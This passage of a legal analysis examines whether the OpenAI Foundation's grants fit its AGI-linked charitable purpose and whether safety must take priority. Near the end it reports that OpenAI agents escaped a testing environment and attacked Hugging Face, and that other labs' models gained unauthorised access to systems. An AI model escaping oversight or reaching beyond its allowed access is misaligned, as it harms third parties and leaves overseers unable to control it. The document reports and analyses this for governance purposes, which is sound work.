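OpenAI explained most fully how good works fit its mission in a May 2025 letter from its lawyers, Ann O'Leary and William Savitt, to Rob Bonta. They wrote that the restructuring would give the nonprofit the resources to "support a future of democratized AI with real impact" in areas such as health, education, public services and scientific discovery. They presented this support as a way to advance the mission, not as an addition to it.

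Nearly all of the examples in the letter involve AI. OpenAI was bringing together more than 1,000 scientists at national laboratories to use AI in their research. It had committed $50 million in grants, computing and access to its models to a consortium with 15 research institutions. It was also working with several California nonprofits:

- Mobile Pathways, which uses AI to give immigration advocates up-to-date information for asylum seekers;
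- the California Journalism Project, on AI tools that help journalists analyse public information;
- Common Sense Media, on a free online course about AI;
- the Hidden Genius Project, which trains young people of colour in technology, leadership and entrepreneurship.

Every description except the Hidden Genius Project's mentions AI. The letter therefore supports the AGI-linked reading much better than the general-benefit reading. If the lawyers had thought any good use of OpenAI's money was enough, they would not have needed to connect the examples to AI, although they may have done so just to be careful.

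They were less careful about the difference between AI and AGI. They described the work with the California nonprofits as part of "the mission of making AGI available to all", although OpenAI had no AGI at the time. The OpenAI Foundation has since used both terms in a single recruitment notice, published after it hired its first staff in March 2026. The notice opens with the aim of helping to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but its standard closing description has the Foundation dedicated to ensuring that "AI" does so. The certificate refers to AGI, which raises the question of whether today's models count.

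The notice also contains the Foundation's broadest account of its purpose. The Foundation claims "a broad mandate" and argues that fulfilling AGI's promise will take "more than advances in AI itself". It wants to use AI in science and medicine, strengthen resilience, expand what civil society can do, and build organisations that can turn new AI capabilities into benefits for large numbers of people. All of these aims are still tied to AI. In March 2026, Taylor gave a similar reason for the community grants, writing that local groups are well placed "to help people navigate AI-driven change".

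OpenAI's earlier conduct suggests that it never treated its purpose as limited to safety. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023) reports about $2.6 million in grants for that year. It also describes work since the nonprofit's founding, including research on economic impact and a study of basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments). OpenAI had supported charities concerned with technology, economic impact and justice, and had more recently formed partnerships with a journalism institute at New York University and with Operation HOPE, a financial education charity.

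This record would help the Foundation more in California, where courts give more weight to a charity's conduct, than in Delaware, but its value is limited in both states. The grants were small, and OpenAI signed the return in November 2024, a month before it announced a plan for the nonprofit to focus on health care, education and science. A charity also can't widen its purpose by spending money outside it for several years. The basic income study fits the AGI-linked reading easily, since OpenAI defines AGI by its ability to do people's jobs, but some other partnerships would need more explanation.

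### What nonprofit-law scholars have said

Chan Loui and Horwitz made the clearest scholarly case against a broad purpose in Bloomberg Law in February 2025. They accepted that charitable work in health care, education and science could do a lot of good, but thought such purposes "don't have much to do with the specific goal" of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone.

This strong language from two specialists is hard to reconcile with the general-benefit reading. Its relevance to the Foundation's present grants is less certain, because Chan Loui and Horwitz were assessing an earlier OpenAI plan, under which the nonprofit would have given up control of the business and concentrated on grants. They treated this as a change of purpose and asked whether the new purposes were as close as possible to the old one, which is the standard a court applies when a charity can no longer pursue its original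 purpose. Health care in general could fail that test even if the existing purpose allowed a grant for a particular use of AI in medicine.

They also said that a nonprofit without control should monitor, evaluate and report on AI companies, including OpenAI's own business. That is close to a safety-only programme, but they proposed it as a condition of the restructuring and did not claim that the certificate ruled out everything else.

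In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz worried that OpenAI's for-profit businesses would put their own interests ahead of the nonprofit purpose. Aprill later wrote about the Foundation's tax status, specifically whether it is a private foundation. Both issues affect how the Foundation operates, but neither settles which causes fall within its purpose.

Michael Dorff, who teaches at UCLA, and Tyler Whitmer, one of the organisers of Not for Private Gain, describe the mission as ensuring that AGI "is safe and benefits all of humanity". This wording gives safety more prominence than the certificate's opening phrase does, but keeps benefit as a separate element. They also asked OpenAI to explain in more detail, in the company's certificate, what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. Their request suggests that even critics who wanted to enforce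 the mission strictly thought the existing wording left a good deal open to interpretation.

### How Not for Private Gain changed its position

In an April 2025 open letter from Not for Private Gain, more than 30 signatories argued that a foundation devoted to health care, education and science, however beneficial, "would not advance OpenAI's specific charitable purpose".

The same letter was more permissive in another passage. The signatories set aside whether OpenAI's charitable plans were consistent with its purpose, but wrote that the nonprofit was "currently free to pursue ambitious charitable initiatives" and pointed out that it had made grants before. They mainly objected to the nonprofit giving up control of the company in exchange for the chance to do more charitable work.

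In May, after OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, Not For Private Gain (2025) wrote with appreciation that OpenAI had abandoned any plan it might have had to change the nonprofit's purpose. In November, after the restructuring was complete, the group thought it unclear whether the nonprofit would have kept its mission at all under the original plan, and noted that the philanthropy proposed in that plan had no explicit connection to AI safety or security.

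It was more positive about the new plans for health, curing diseases and AI resilience, which it called "laudable" if OpenAI carried them out well. It also welcomed the greater attention to problems related to AI safety. But it raised the concern that the Foundation might act out of self-interest, for example by favouring job training that taught people to use ChatGPT, because the company would gain customers.

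In September 2026, Not For Private Gain concluded that the Foundation's announced grant areas were aligned with its directors' duty to the mission. Those areas were life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and supporting communities. The group's complaints were now about how the Foundation worked. It thought the Foundation was giving money away too slowly and objected to using charitable funds for things the company could and would have paid for itself. It also criticised Bret Taylor for testifying that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" while the company "ensures safety". The group believed that spending money could never fulfil the charitable purpose without proper oversight of the company.

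The change was partly because the Foundation had kept control of the company, so grants no longer looked like a substitute for control, and had added programmes on AI's risks and its effects on jobs. The people speaking for the group had also changed. Five people from two advocacy organisations signed the 2026 review, and of these only Whitmer and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI had signed the original letter. We can't tell from the review whether the law professors who signed in 2025 would now agree.

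Still, the group went from saying that a foundation devoted to health care would not advance the purpose to finding work on diseases aligned with that purpose, though curing diseases is not obviously closer to AGI than health care is. The two positions are easiest to reconcile if the group now thinks that medical work serves the mission when it uses AI and the Foundation also addresses AI's dangers, but the review does not include this explanation. The Foundation's lawyers could fairly quote the finding as a concession from well-informed critics. It would not bind a judge, who would still want to know what connected a particular medical grant to AGI.

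## Do the Foundation's grants fit its purpose?

On the AGI-linked reading, most of the money the OpenAI Foundation has announced fits its purpose. The doubtful cases are the unrestricted grants to community groups and a few medical projects that would be almost as useful if AI did not exist. Federal tax law is less strict than the purpose clause about all of these grants, because it treats medicine, education and feeding the poor as charitable. But tax law does not let the Foundation spend its money mainly to benefit the company, and critics have raised a similar concern about a jobs initiative called RAISE US.

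### What has the Foundation pledged, and what has it paid?

The Foundation's largest figure is a $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience, which Taylor announced in October 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) reported that the Foundation had not said how quickly it would give the money away. In March 2026 Taylor wrote that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programmes. Some of that $1 billion counts towards the $25 billion, so adding the two pledges together would count some of the money twice.

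Some of the later announcements are firmer than others. *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, by Siddarth and Zaremba, described the money for jobs as a commitment that would pay for partnerships and the Foundation's own work as well as grants. Trefethen, on Alzheimer's, and Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, wrote of grants that the Foundation was still finalising. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) named some of the projects the Foundation was supporting. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* announced the last grants from its first community fund, and the Rockefeller Foundation has since announced a joint programme for cities.

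| Announced | Amount | For | Stage when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $25 billion | Health and AI resilience | Pledge |
| December 2025 | $40.5 million | 208 community nonprofits | Awarded |
| March 2026 | At least $1 billion | Four areas, over a year | Pledge |
| April 2026 | More than $100 million | Alzheimer's research at six institutions | Being finalised |
| Spring 2026 | $9.5 million | Nonprofits that use AI | Awarded |
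| May 2026 | $250 million | AI's effects on jobs and the economy | Pledge |
| June 2026 | More than $130 million | AI resilience | Being finalised |
| September 2026 | More than $125 million | Open health data | Grants announced |
| October 2026 | $50 million | 163 community nonprofits | Awarded |
| Autumn 2026 | $50 million, with the Rockefeller Foundation | AI in city services | Pledge, with a call for proposals |

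The grants the Foundation has announced since its March pledge, including those it was still finalising, total about $415 million. It is unclear how much of this has reached the recipients. The only total for actual giving is from the Foundation's tax filing for 2025, in which it reported about $41 million in grants. Its return for 2026 is not due until May 2027, and the Foundation can extend that deadline by six months.

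### How the Foundation links each programme to its mission

The Foundation justifies its medical grants by arguing that AI can speed up science. Trefethen called the search for an Alzheimer's treatment "a clear test of AI's ability" to change human health.

Some of the Alzheimer's projects depend on AI. Researchers at the Arc Institute in California plan to expose model brain tissue to different combinations of genetic and environmental risks, train AI models on the results, and use the models to choose the next experiments. The Institute for Protein Design in Seattle uses AI to design molecules that act on the disease's targets. According to Trefethen, researchers have tested more than 100 Alzheimer's drugs in clinical trials since 2000, and almost all failed or had unwanted side effects. The Foundation hopes AI-designed molecules will do better.

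Much of this money will pay for ordinary laboratory work. Gizmodo's *The OpenAI Foundation’s New Alzheimer’s Effort* noted that the Foundation was funding humans to do jobs. The laboratory work does not weaken the link to AI, because scientists can only find out whether an AI-designed drug works by testing it in cells, tissues and animals.

Mahajan and Trefethen gave a related reason for funding health data. They expect many of the remaining breakthroughs in biology to need more observations as well as better models. AI has begun to produce new knowledge in parts of mathematics, but researchers there can check an answer without collecting data. OpenADMET, one of the projects, will build datasets and competitions to test whether AI can predict how the body absorbs and distributes a drug. The University of North Carolina will directly measure the targets on the surface of tumour cells, which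 should give AI models better data for designing personalised cancer vaccines.

CTD Commons is a weaker case. It will try to acquire the regulatory files of failed or shelved drug programmes and publish them for everyone to use. AI could read these files quickly, but Josh Morrison, who leads CTD Commons, said the project's value lay in reducing duplication and cost and getting more out of clinical research. Drug developers would have wanted those benefits in 1995, well before current AI systems existed.

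Mahajan and Trefethen also wrote that public data was "a strong fit for the OpenAI Foundation" because some valuable datasets are never created when no single institution has enough incentive to pay for them. That reason has nothing to do with AI and would apply to any rich funder. If the board relied on it alone, the board would have shown that the grants were wise but not that they were within the Foundation's purpose.

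Zaremba describes AI resilience as the work society must do to reduce AI's risks so that society can benefit most from AI. The programme covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba recalls that OpenAI's early team thought the mission depended mainly on solving technical alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The Foundation now regards alignment as one part of the work.

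Even here, the connection to AI sometimes depends on why the Foundation is paying. Air-cleaning systems and protective equipment stop ordinary flu as well as engineered viruses, and Taylor wrote that the programme would cover natural outbreaks too. Zaremba argues for such general defences on the grounds that AI could help an attacker create many kinds of pathogen, so it would be a mistake to prepare for only one. That gives this particular charity a good reason to buy air filters, which would otherwise be ordinary public health spending.

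The jobs programme is easier to connect to the Foundation's purpose, because the purpose clause expressly mentions related economic work and Siddarth and Zaremba expect AI to cause huge economic changes. Zaremba considers the programme part of the resilience agenda, but wrote that the Foundation was running it separately because the economic transition was so large.

The Foundation says its community grants are meant to help trusted local groups explore AI and to give the people they serve influence over how it is used. *Committing to communities*, which opened the second round of applications, offered support to nonprofits "engaging with AI to advance their missions". Some of the Foundation's examples fit this well. The Rural Opportunity Institute in North Carolina used AI in its back office while helping schools claim public funding, and its partner schools doubled their Medicaid revenue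 and tripled the number of students receiving mental health services. JustFix, in New York, is exploring AI tools to help renters understand their rent records and deal with eviction. Other recipients are "just beginning to ask what the technology could make possible", and their connection to the mission is much weaker.

The OpenAI Foundation's newest programmes are closely related to AI. It has announced a programme on AI forecasting for smallholder farmers, and its programme with the Rockefeller Foundation invites cities around the world to propose uses of advanced AI in public services. The worldwide invitation also partly answers the objection that grants confined to the United States do little for the rest of humanity.

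### Five test cases

The table applies the three readings to five kinds of grant. The safety example is invented because Zaremba's announcement named no recipients. The lithium trial is also invented, but it closely follows a plan Trefethen described.

| Grant | Safety-only reading | AGI-linked reading | General-benefit reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI safety research:** a university tests whether AI models deceive their supervisors (invented) | Fits | Fits | Fits |
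| **AI-assisted disease research:** protein design for Alzheimer's (real) | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| **Disease research without AI:** a conventional trial of lithium orotate for Alzheimer's (invented) | Does not fit | Probably does not fit | Fits |
| **Help for workers displaced by AI:** RAISE US (real) | Mostly does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| **Unrestricted community grant:** Franklin Food Bank (real) | Does not fit | Depends on why the board chose it | Fits |

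Lithium orotate, a lithium salt sold as a dietary supplement, reversed signs of Alzheimer's and restored memory in mice. Bruce Yankner, a neurologist at Harvard, hopes it will also help people with the disease. Trefethen lists it, with the off-patent shingles vaccine, among treatments that need better evidence but that companies have little incentive to test. This is an excellent reason for a medical charity to pay for a trial, but researchers can run one without AI by giving lithium orotate to half of the patients and a placebo to the rest, then comparing their memories.

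The Foundation could strengthen its case by connecting the trial to its other work. It plans to use AI to analyse anonymised patient data. If that analysis had identified lithium as promising, a trial would test whether the AI was right. Researchers could also design the trial to produce data for training future models.

The rule in *Denckla* has no exception for small sums, so it would be less convincing to defend the trial as a small part of a programme built around AI.

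It is hard to tell which workers AI has displaced. A call-centre worker might have lost a job to a chatbot, to a cheaper call centre abroad, or to both. The board could fund retraining for people who worked in occupations where AI is plausibly replacing workers, and the grant would fit the AGI-linked reading even if some trainees had lost their jobs for other reasons. Someone who held the safety-only reading might accept research into how governments should manage AI's effect on jobs, but probably not the retraining.

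### Why the unrestricted grants are the hardest to justify

The board can defend a Foundation grant for a particular project by citing the project. Franklin Food Bank may spend its grant on anything that serves its mission, so the board can defend that grant only by citing its reasons for choosing the food bank.

Some unrestricted grants are easier to justify than others, because each recipient is still bound by its own purpose. Bloomberg Law reported that the first round went to groups working on AI literacy, technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans, among other things. A group that exists only to teach AI literacy will spend the money on that even if the grant agreement doesn't require it. A grant to a veterans' charity is harder to justify, because the charity could spend all of it on counselling that has nothing to do with AI.

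The Foundation lets community groups use any company's AI tools, or none, which sensibly guards against the suspicion that the grants are really marketing for ChatGPT. But grants that don't require any use of AI are harder to connect to a purpose that names AGI. The Foundation could reduce this difficulty by requiring recipients to explore AI in some way, while letting them choose the tools or decide afterwards that they don't want any.

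Requiring recipients to spend their grants on AI would not always change what they do. Suppose the food bank already planned to spend $20,000 of its own money on AI software. If the Foundation gave it $20,000 restricted to that software, the food bank could spend its own $20,000 on a freezer instead. The restriction would make the grant look better on paper, but the food bank would buy the same things it would have bought with an unrestricted grant.

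Unrestricted grants also make practical sense. A small charity usually knows its own needs better than a distant funder, and it will struggle to experiment with AI if it can't pay its rent. Grants averaged about $195,000 in the December 2025 round and about $307,000 in the October 2026 round, and either amount could pay for several staff at a small organisation.

The board's best protection is a record that it makes before awarding the grants. For a group such as a food bank, it could set out:

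- how the fund serves the purpose clause, for example by spreading the "associated benefits" of the technology;
- why it chose this group, including any plans or questions the group has about AI and whether the people it serves would otherwise miss out;
- what it expects the group to try or learn during the grant;
- how the group will share what it learns, even if it decides that AI is not worth using.

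A hypothetical grant record for Franklin Food Bank might note that staff planned to try AI for predicting demand and translating notices, and would tell other food banks what worked. The board would then have an AI-related reason for the grant, even if the staff tried the tools, disliked them and spent the rest of the money on a freezer. A court would normally judge the directors on what they knew at the time, so a disappointing result would not make the grant improper.

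A written record would not justify every grant. Suppose a church applied for money to run classes that help its older members recognise AI-generated scams. The board could quite easily explain how that grant fits the Foundation's purpose. It could hardly do the same for a new church roof, even if the application mentioned AI in one line. An explanation would also be less convincing if the board wrote it only after someone had complained.

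The October 2026 grants are probably easier to defend than the December 2025 grants, many of which went to groups new to AI. Applicants in the October round described AI products they were using or wanted to learn about, and questions they hoped to explore, so the Foundation probably has written evidence linking many of these grants to AI.

### What federal tax law requires

All five test grants would pass the main federal tests for charities. Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code exempts a charity from income tax only if its founding documents limit it to exempt purposes (the organisational test) and it pursues those purposes in practice (the operational test).

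The statute requires a charity to operate "exclusively" for exempt purposes, but Treasury regulations let it do other things as long as these are an insubstantial part of its activities. The US Supreme Court explained in *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945) that an organisation with even one substantial non-exempt purpose does not qualify, however good its other purposes are.

Exempt purposes are very broad. Under the regulations, they include relief of the poor and the advancement of education, science and religion, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long accepted the promotion of health as charitable. A grant to Franklin Food Bank relieves poverty, and the lithium trial would advance both science and health. The church roof would probably qualify too, because it would help to advance religion.

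These tests do not limit a charity to the cause its founders chose. A charity set up only to protect whales could probably fund a food bank without losing its tax exemption, although its state attorney general might object that the grant was outside the charity's purpose.

### When a grant mainly serves the company

Federal law is stricter about who benefits. No part of a charity's net earnings may go to insiders, such as its founders or directors. A charity also may not operate for the benefit of private interests in general, including a company's. The second rule allows incidental benefits, which are an unavoidable by-product of helping the public and small compared with the public benefit. In 1970, for example, the IRS ruled that a group cleaning up a lake the public used for recreation was charitable, even though lakeside property owners also gained.

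In *American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner* (1989), the Tax Court upheld the IRS's refusal to exempt a school that trained people to run political campaigns. The school's teaching was educational, but nearly all of the graduates who went into campaign work did so for Republicans, and the court found that the school gave Republican candidates and organisations more than an incidental benefit.

A Foundation grant for a course that taught people to use only ChatGPT would raise a similar problem. The students might learn something useful, but OpenAI would gain customers. If the course let them compare several companies' tools, it would be much easier to call any benefit to OpenAI incidental.

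The Foundation owns 26 percent of the company, so it could reply that some of the company's gains are its own, but most belong to other shareholders. Suppose the Foundation gave schools $10 million to buy ChatGPT subscriptions. Even if the whole sum were profit for the company, only about $2.6 million would belong to the Foundation. The other $7.4 million would belong to Microsoft and other shareholders.

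The programme with the Rockefeller Foundation invites cities to adopt frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and OpenAI is one of the few companies that make them. The programme would be easier to defend if cities could choose any developer's models, as the community groups can.

State law raises the same concern, because directors who vote on grants owe their loyalty to the Foundation, not the company. According to Not For Private Gain, every member of the Foundation's board except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board as of September 2026. The Foundation has announced that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has joined its board.

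If a grant would clearly help the company, the Foundation would be wise to leave the decision to directors who have no role at the company. Under the business judgment rule, courts normally defer to informed, good-faith decisions by disinterested directors. A director who also owes duties to the company may not count as disinterested when the company stands to gain.

### Should the Foundation have paid for RAISE US?

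Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former governor of Indiana, launched RAISE US in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) describes it as a $500 million effort to help states and employers prepare workers for an economy that AI could reshape. Fortune (2026) listed the OpenAI Foundation among the "companies serving as anchor partners", between Anthropic and Bank of America. Listing a charity among companies illustrates what bothers the Foundation's critics.

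Not For Private Gain pointed out that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing directly from their for-profit businesses. It argued that the Foundation was not supposed to be "an ordinary PR or government affairs arm", and that it falls short of its mission if it spends money on things the company "can and would have spent on itself".

This objection depends on what the company would have given without the grant. Suppose the Foundation gave RAISE US $20 million. If the company would otherwise have given the same amount, the grant saved it $20 million and did nothing extra for workers. If the company would have given nothing, workers gained $20 million and the company gained some goodwill, which would normally count as an incidental benefit. It would be far more serious if the Foundation had fulfilled the company's own binding promise to contribute, but Not For Private Gain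 did not allege that.

The public evidence is mixed. OpenAI's rivals paid with their own money, which suggests that AI companies have their own reasons to support the project. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 projects on economic opportunity and resilience. The grants apparently came from the company, not the Foundation, so the company seems willing to fund similar work. But the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) states that major philanthropies joined the effort along with companies, so a charitable donor was not out of place.

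RAISE US could also affect the company through policy. According to Fortune, it is exploring changes to corporate taxes and other incentives that might keep people in work. An AI company has an interest in those changes, which gives the board another reason to explain why the charity should pay rather than the company. The board could ask the company how much it would contribute without the Foundation's grant, and record that the Foundation's money came on top of that.

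None of this means that helping workers falls outside the Foundation's purpose. Not For Private Gain itself found the jobs programme aligned with the mission and did not claim that the Foundation had broken tax law.

The same review raised a version of this problem that could be much more expensive. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the federal government a 5 percent stake. It has not said whether its own contribution would be new shares or existing ones, possibly including the Foundation's. If the company issued new shares, every shareholder's stake would shrink slightly, and the Foundation's would fall from 26 percent to about 24.7 percent. If the Foundation supplied all of the shares, its stake would fall to 21 percent and the other investors would lose nothing. At the September 2026 valuation, the difference would cost the Foundation more than $20 billion. A gift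 to the government can be charitable, but the board would have to explain why the Foundation should bear a cost that the other investors would otherwise share.

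## Must AI safety come first?

The law probably does not require the Foundation to put AI safety first. The Foundation's purpose clause does not rank safety above medicine, jobs or community work, or reserve a share of the money for it, and courts normally let directors choose among the causes a charity's purpose permits. Directors who neglected safety altogether would find that choice much harder to defend. But the Foundation can work for safety by controlling the company as well as by making grants, so a critic alleging neglect has to look at both.

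### The case for a legal priority

Someone who has to ensure a result must deal with whatever could prevent it. If a charity exists to ensure that a ferry serves a group of islands, its directors should repair a hole in the hull before they buy comfortable seats. On this argument, the Foundation may spread the benefits of AGI only after it has done what it can to stop AGI from going badly wrong.

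Some failures are also worse than others because nobody can reverse them. A foundation that gives too little to food banks this year can give more next year, but if people permanently lose control of AGI, no later grant can fix that, and the other benefits are probably lost too.

Christiano (2026), one of the Foundation's directors, estimated in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control was 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three years. Christiano described these numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model, and added that most people could die if it happened.

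A critic could use *Oberly* to turn this into a legal argument. Under the Delaware Supreme Court's test in that case, the people running a charity exceed their authority if they do something that is a "palpable and identifiable threat" to its goals, and the critic could say that ignoring the risk of losing control of AGI meets that test. But a grant to an Alzheimer's laboratory doesn't create the danger, and choosing it over a safety grant leaves the danger roughly unchanged. The test would fit much better if the directors let their own company release a model they knew to be dangerous.

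*Queen of Angels* is more useful to the critic. The California Court of Appeal was willing to let a hospital charity fund other good work, but not to let it give up the hospital. If safety is a main part of the Foundation's purpose, the same reasoning would stop the board from abandoning it. That would set a minimum for safety work without requiring that safety come first, and the case gives no way to work out that minimum.

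Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has also used language that suggests safety ranks above OpenAI's other responsibilities. In a Delaware Department of Justice press release, she said that she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would hold OpenAI to its responsibilities, "including and especially safety", and she did not limit the remark to the company's products. But she was announcing an agreement whose safety terms all concern the company and its models, and a press release cannot add a ranking to a certificate of incorporation. Her remark suggests that a Delaware attorney general might be sympathetic to a complaint about priorities, but it is weaker evidence that the complaint would succeed.

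### Why a court would probably leave the choice to the board

The certificate's opening phrase does not mention safety, and the sentence that mentions it only lists what the nonprofit may support, including education and economic work. That sentence does not rank these causes, so a judge would have to add a ranking to put safety first.

The purpose clause has no rule for choosing between charitable causes. OpenAI's lawyers could have written one, since they set explicit priorities in other documents. The 2023 agreement with investors puts the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, and the company's certificate requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

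*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) opens with a line from OpenAI's Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". This line puts humanity ahead of investors, but it doesn't rank the ways of helping humanity.

Courts are also poorly equipped to divide a charity's budget. A cancer charity's purpose might cover research, screening and patient care. If its directors spent 80 percent of the budget on care one year because a hospice was about to close, a scientist might reasonably complain, but a judge would have no standard for deciding that 80 percent was unlawful and 60 percent was lawful. In *Denckla*, the Delaware Supreme Court took much the same view of the size of the grant. Anyone who asked a court to reserve part of the Foundation's money for safety would have to name a percentage, and the certificate gives no basis for choosing one.

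Management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune that it will be hard to hold either OpenAI board accountable for safety because neither mission explicitly mentions it. Ebrahim overlooks the word "safely" in the certificate's second sentence, which makes safety part of the purpose. But Ebrahim seems right that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for putting safety first.

The duty of care requires the directors to inform themselves about AI risk before they decide how to divide the money. A board that allocated $1 billion without asking how likely an AI disaster was, or what money could do to prevent one, would be open to criticism however it split the total. With Christiano on the board, the directors could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk. But if they have discussed it seriously and still prefer to spend more on medicine, a court would probably accept their decision.

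### Can the Foundation serve safety without grants?

The Foundation has a power over a leading AI developer that few other charities have. Its Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Foundation can therefore reasonably argue that its grants are not the only measure of its commitment to safety.

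Using that power can also cost the Foundation more than its grants do. If the committee delayed an important model and the company's value fell by 1 percent as a result, the Foundation's stake would lose about $2 billion on paper, twice what it planned to spend on all its programmes in the year from March 2026.

Christiano wants AI developers to strengthen their safeguards, slow development where necessary, share evidence about risk and work towards common standards. A grant to a university can't make OpenAI do any of this, but the people who appoint the company's directors probably can.

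Control reaches only one developer, but the Foundation's purpose is for AGI to benefit humanity whoever builds it. *Not For Private Gain* noted that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The committee has no authority over either company. But grants can pay for research that every developer can use, and for defences against models that OpenAI didn't make.

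The argument from control also depends on the Foundation actually using its power.

### The committee's record

The best evidence that the committee acts is the testimony of its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2026 Kolter testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". On many other occasions, he said, it had delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. He also said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

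The testimony shows that the committee's power exists in practice, which some critics had doubted. Its effect is harder to judge because the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The company's lack of resistance could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything expensive.

A more severe test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests did not have to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. The company patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models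 were responsible.

These models were still in testing, so the power to halt a release would not have helped. But the committee also oversees model development, which includes testing. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether staff told the committee about the earlier escapes or, if they did, how it responded. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, so outsiders can't tell exactly which decisions need the committee's consent.

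On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

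Bonta's claims rest on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so a victory for the state would not establish that the charitable purpose puts safety first. The complaint's opening allegations also treat the Foundation and the company as one defendant, which makes it hard to tell what the Foundation's own board allegedly did wrong. The suit still matters to the argument about priorities. If the Foundation defends a modest safety budget by pointing to its control of the company, evidence that it exercised that control poorly weakens that defence.

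*OpenAI Report Card*, a review that critics published a year after the restructuring, also reports that OpenAI dissolved four safety-focused teams over about two years, the last shortly before the Hugging Face attack. A company can reorganise its safety work without doing less of it, so the dissolutions are weaker evidence than the attack, but a committee with an active interest in safety practices would at least have asked about them.

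### Who does the oversight?

Critics can point to testimony at the same trial from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it did not. He said that research and safety were the company's job, and that the nonprofit makes grants and does not carry out research.

Taylor was answering a question about research staff, and the company does do the research, so it would be unfair to treat his answer as a full account of the Foundation's purpose. The answer is still awkward for the Foundation when someone asks why more of its grants don't go to safety. It can argue that it serves safety through its power over the company, or that it is a grantmaker that leaves safety to the company, but it can't argue both.

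Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. Its hires were for grantmaking and general operations, and the committee consisted of part-time directors. The Foundation might have oversight staff it hasn't announced, but it has publicised its other appointments.

Oversight staff would cost little compared with the Foundation's other plans. Ten people at $500,000 each, including overheads, would cost $5 million a year, or half of one percent of $1 billion. The company must lend the Foundation the employees it reasonably needs, free of charge. Borrowed staff could explain how the models work, but they might hesitate to recommend delaying a product their usual employer wanted to sell, so the committee would probably need some staff of its own.

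Outside assessors could fill part of the gap. On the day California sued, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Their findings could help the committee, but the company set up the scheme, and the committee would still need someone to read the findings and decide what to do about them.

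The Foundation made one clear improvement on 9 September, when it appointed Christiano to its board and he joined the Safety and Security Committee. The 2025 agreements gave it until late October 2026 to have a second director, besides Kolter, who does not sit on the company's board, so it met the requirement about six weeks early. A few days before the appointment, Not For Private Gain had complained that the seat was still empty. *OpenAI Report Card* called the appointment the bare minimum, because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. That seems slightly ungenerous, since the agreements did not require the new director to be a specialist in AI safety and the Foundation chose one anyway. On the day he was appointed, Christiano wrote publicly that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

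As of December 2026, the Foundation, which had no chief executive in early September, does not appear to have announced one. The company also does not appear to have published its first annual report on its progress towards the mission, which was probably due by about the end of October. Ebrahim (2026) points out that the company's board has considerable freedom over what it reports, so even a report published on time might not explain what the committee did before the attack.

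### How quickly is the Foundation spending?

In March 2026, the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, which is 0.5 percent of a $200 billion stake. A private foundation of the same size would have to pay out roughly 5 percent a year, or $10 billion. Not For Private Gain made this comparison and found the slow pace surprising, given how soon Sam Altman expected OpenAI to have AGI.

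The exact figures depend on what the stake is worth. The company raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that the Foundation's stake would be worth $221.5 billion if the Foundation still owned 26 percent, but about $190 billion if investors had bought only newly issued shares, which would have reduced its percentage.

| Value of the stake | $1 billion as a share of it | 5 percent of it |
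|---|---|---|
| $167 billion (end of 2025) | 0.60% | $8.4 billion |
| $190 billion | 0.53% | $9.5 billion |
| $200 billion | 0.50% | $10 billion |
| $221.5 billion | 0.45% | $11.1 billion |

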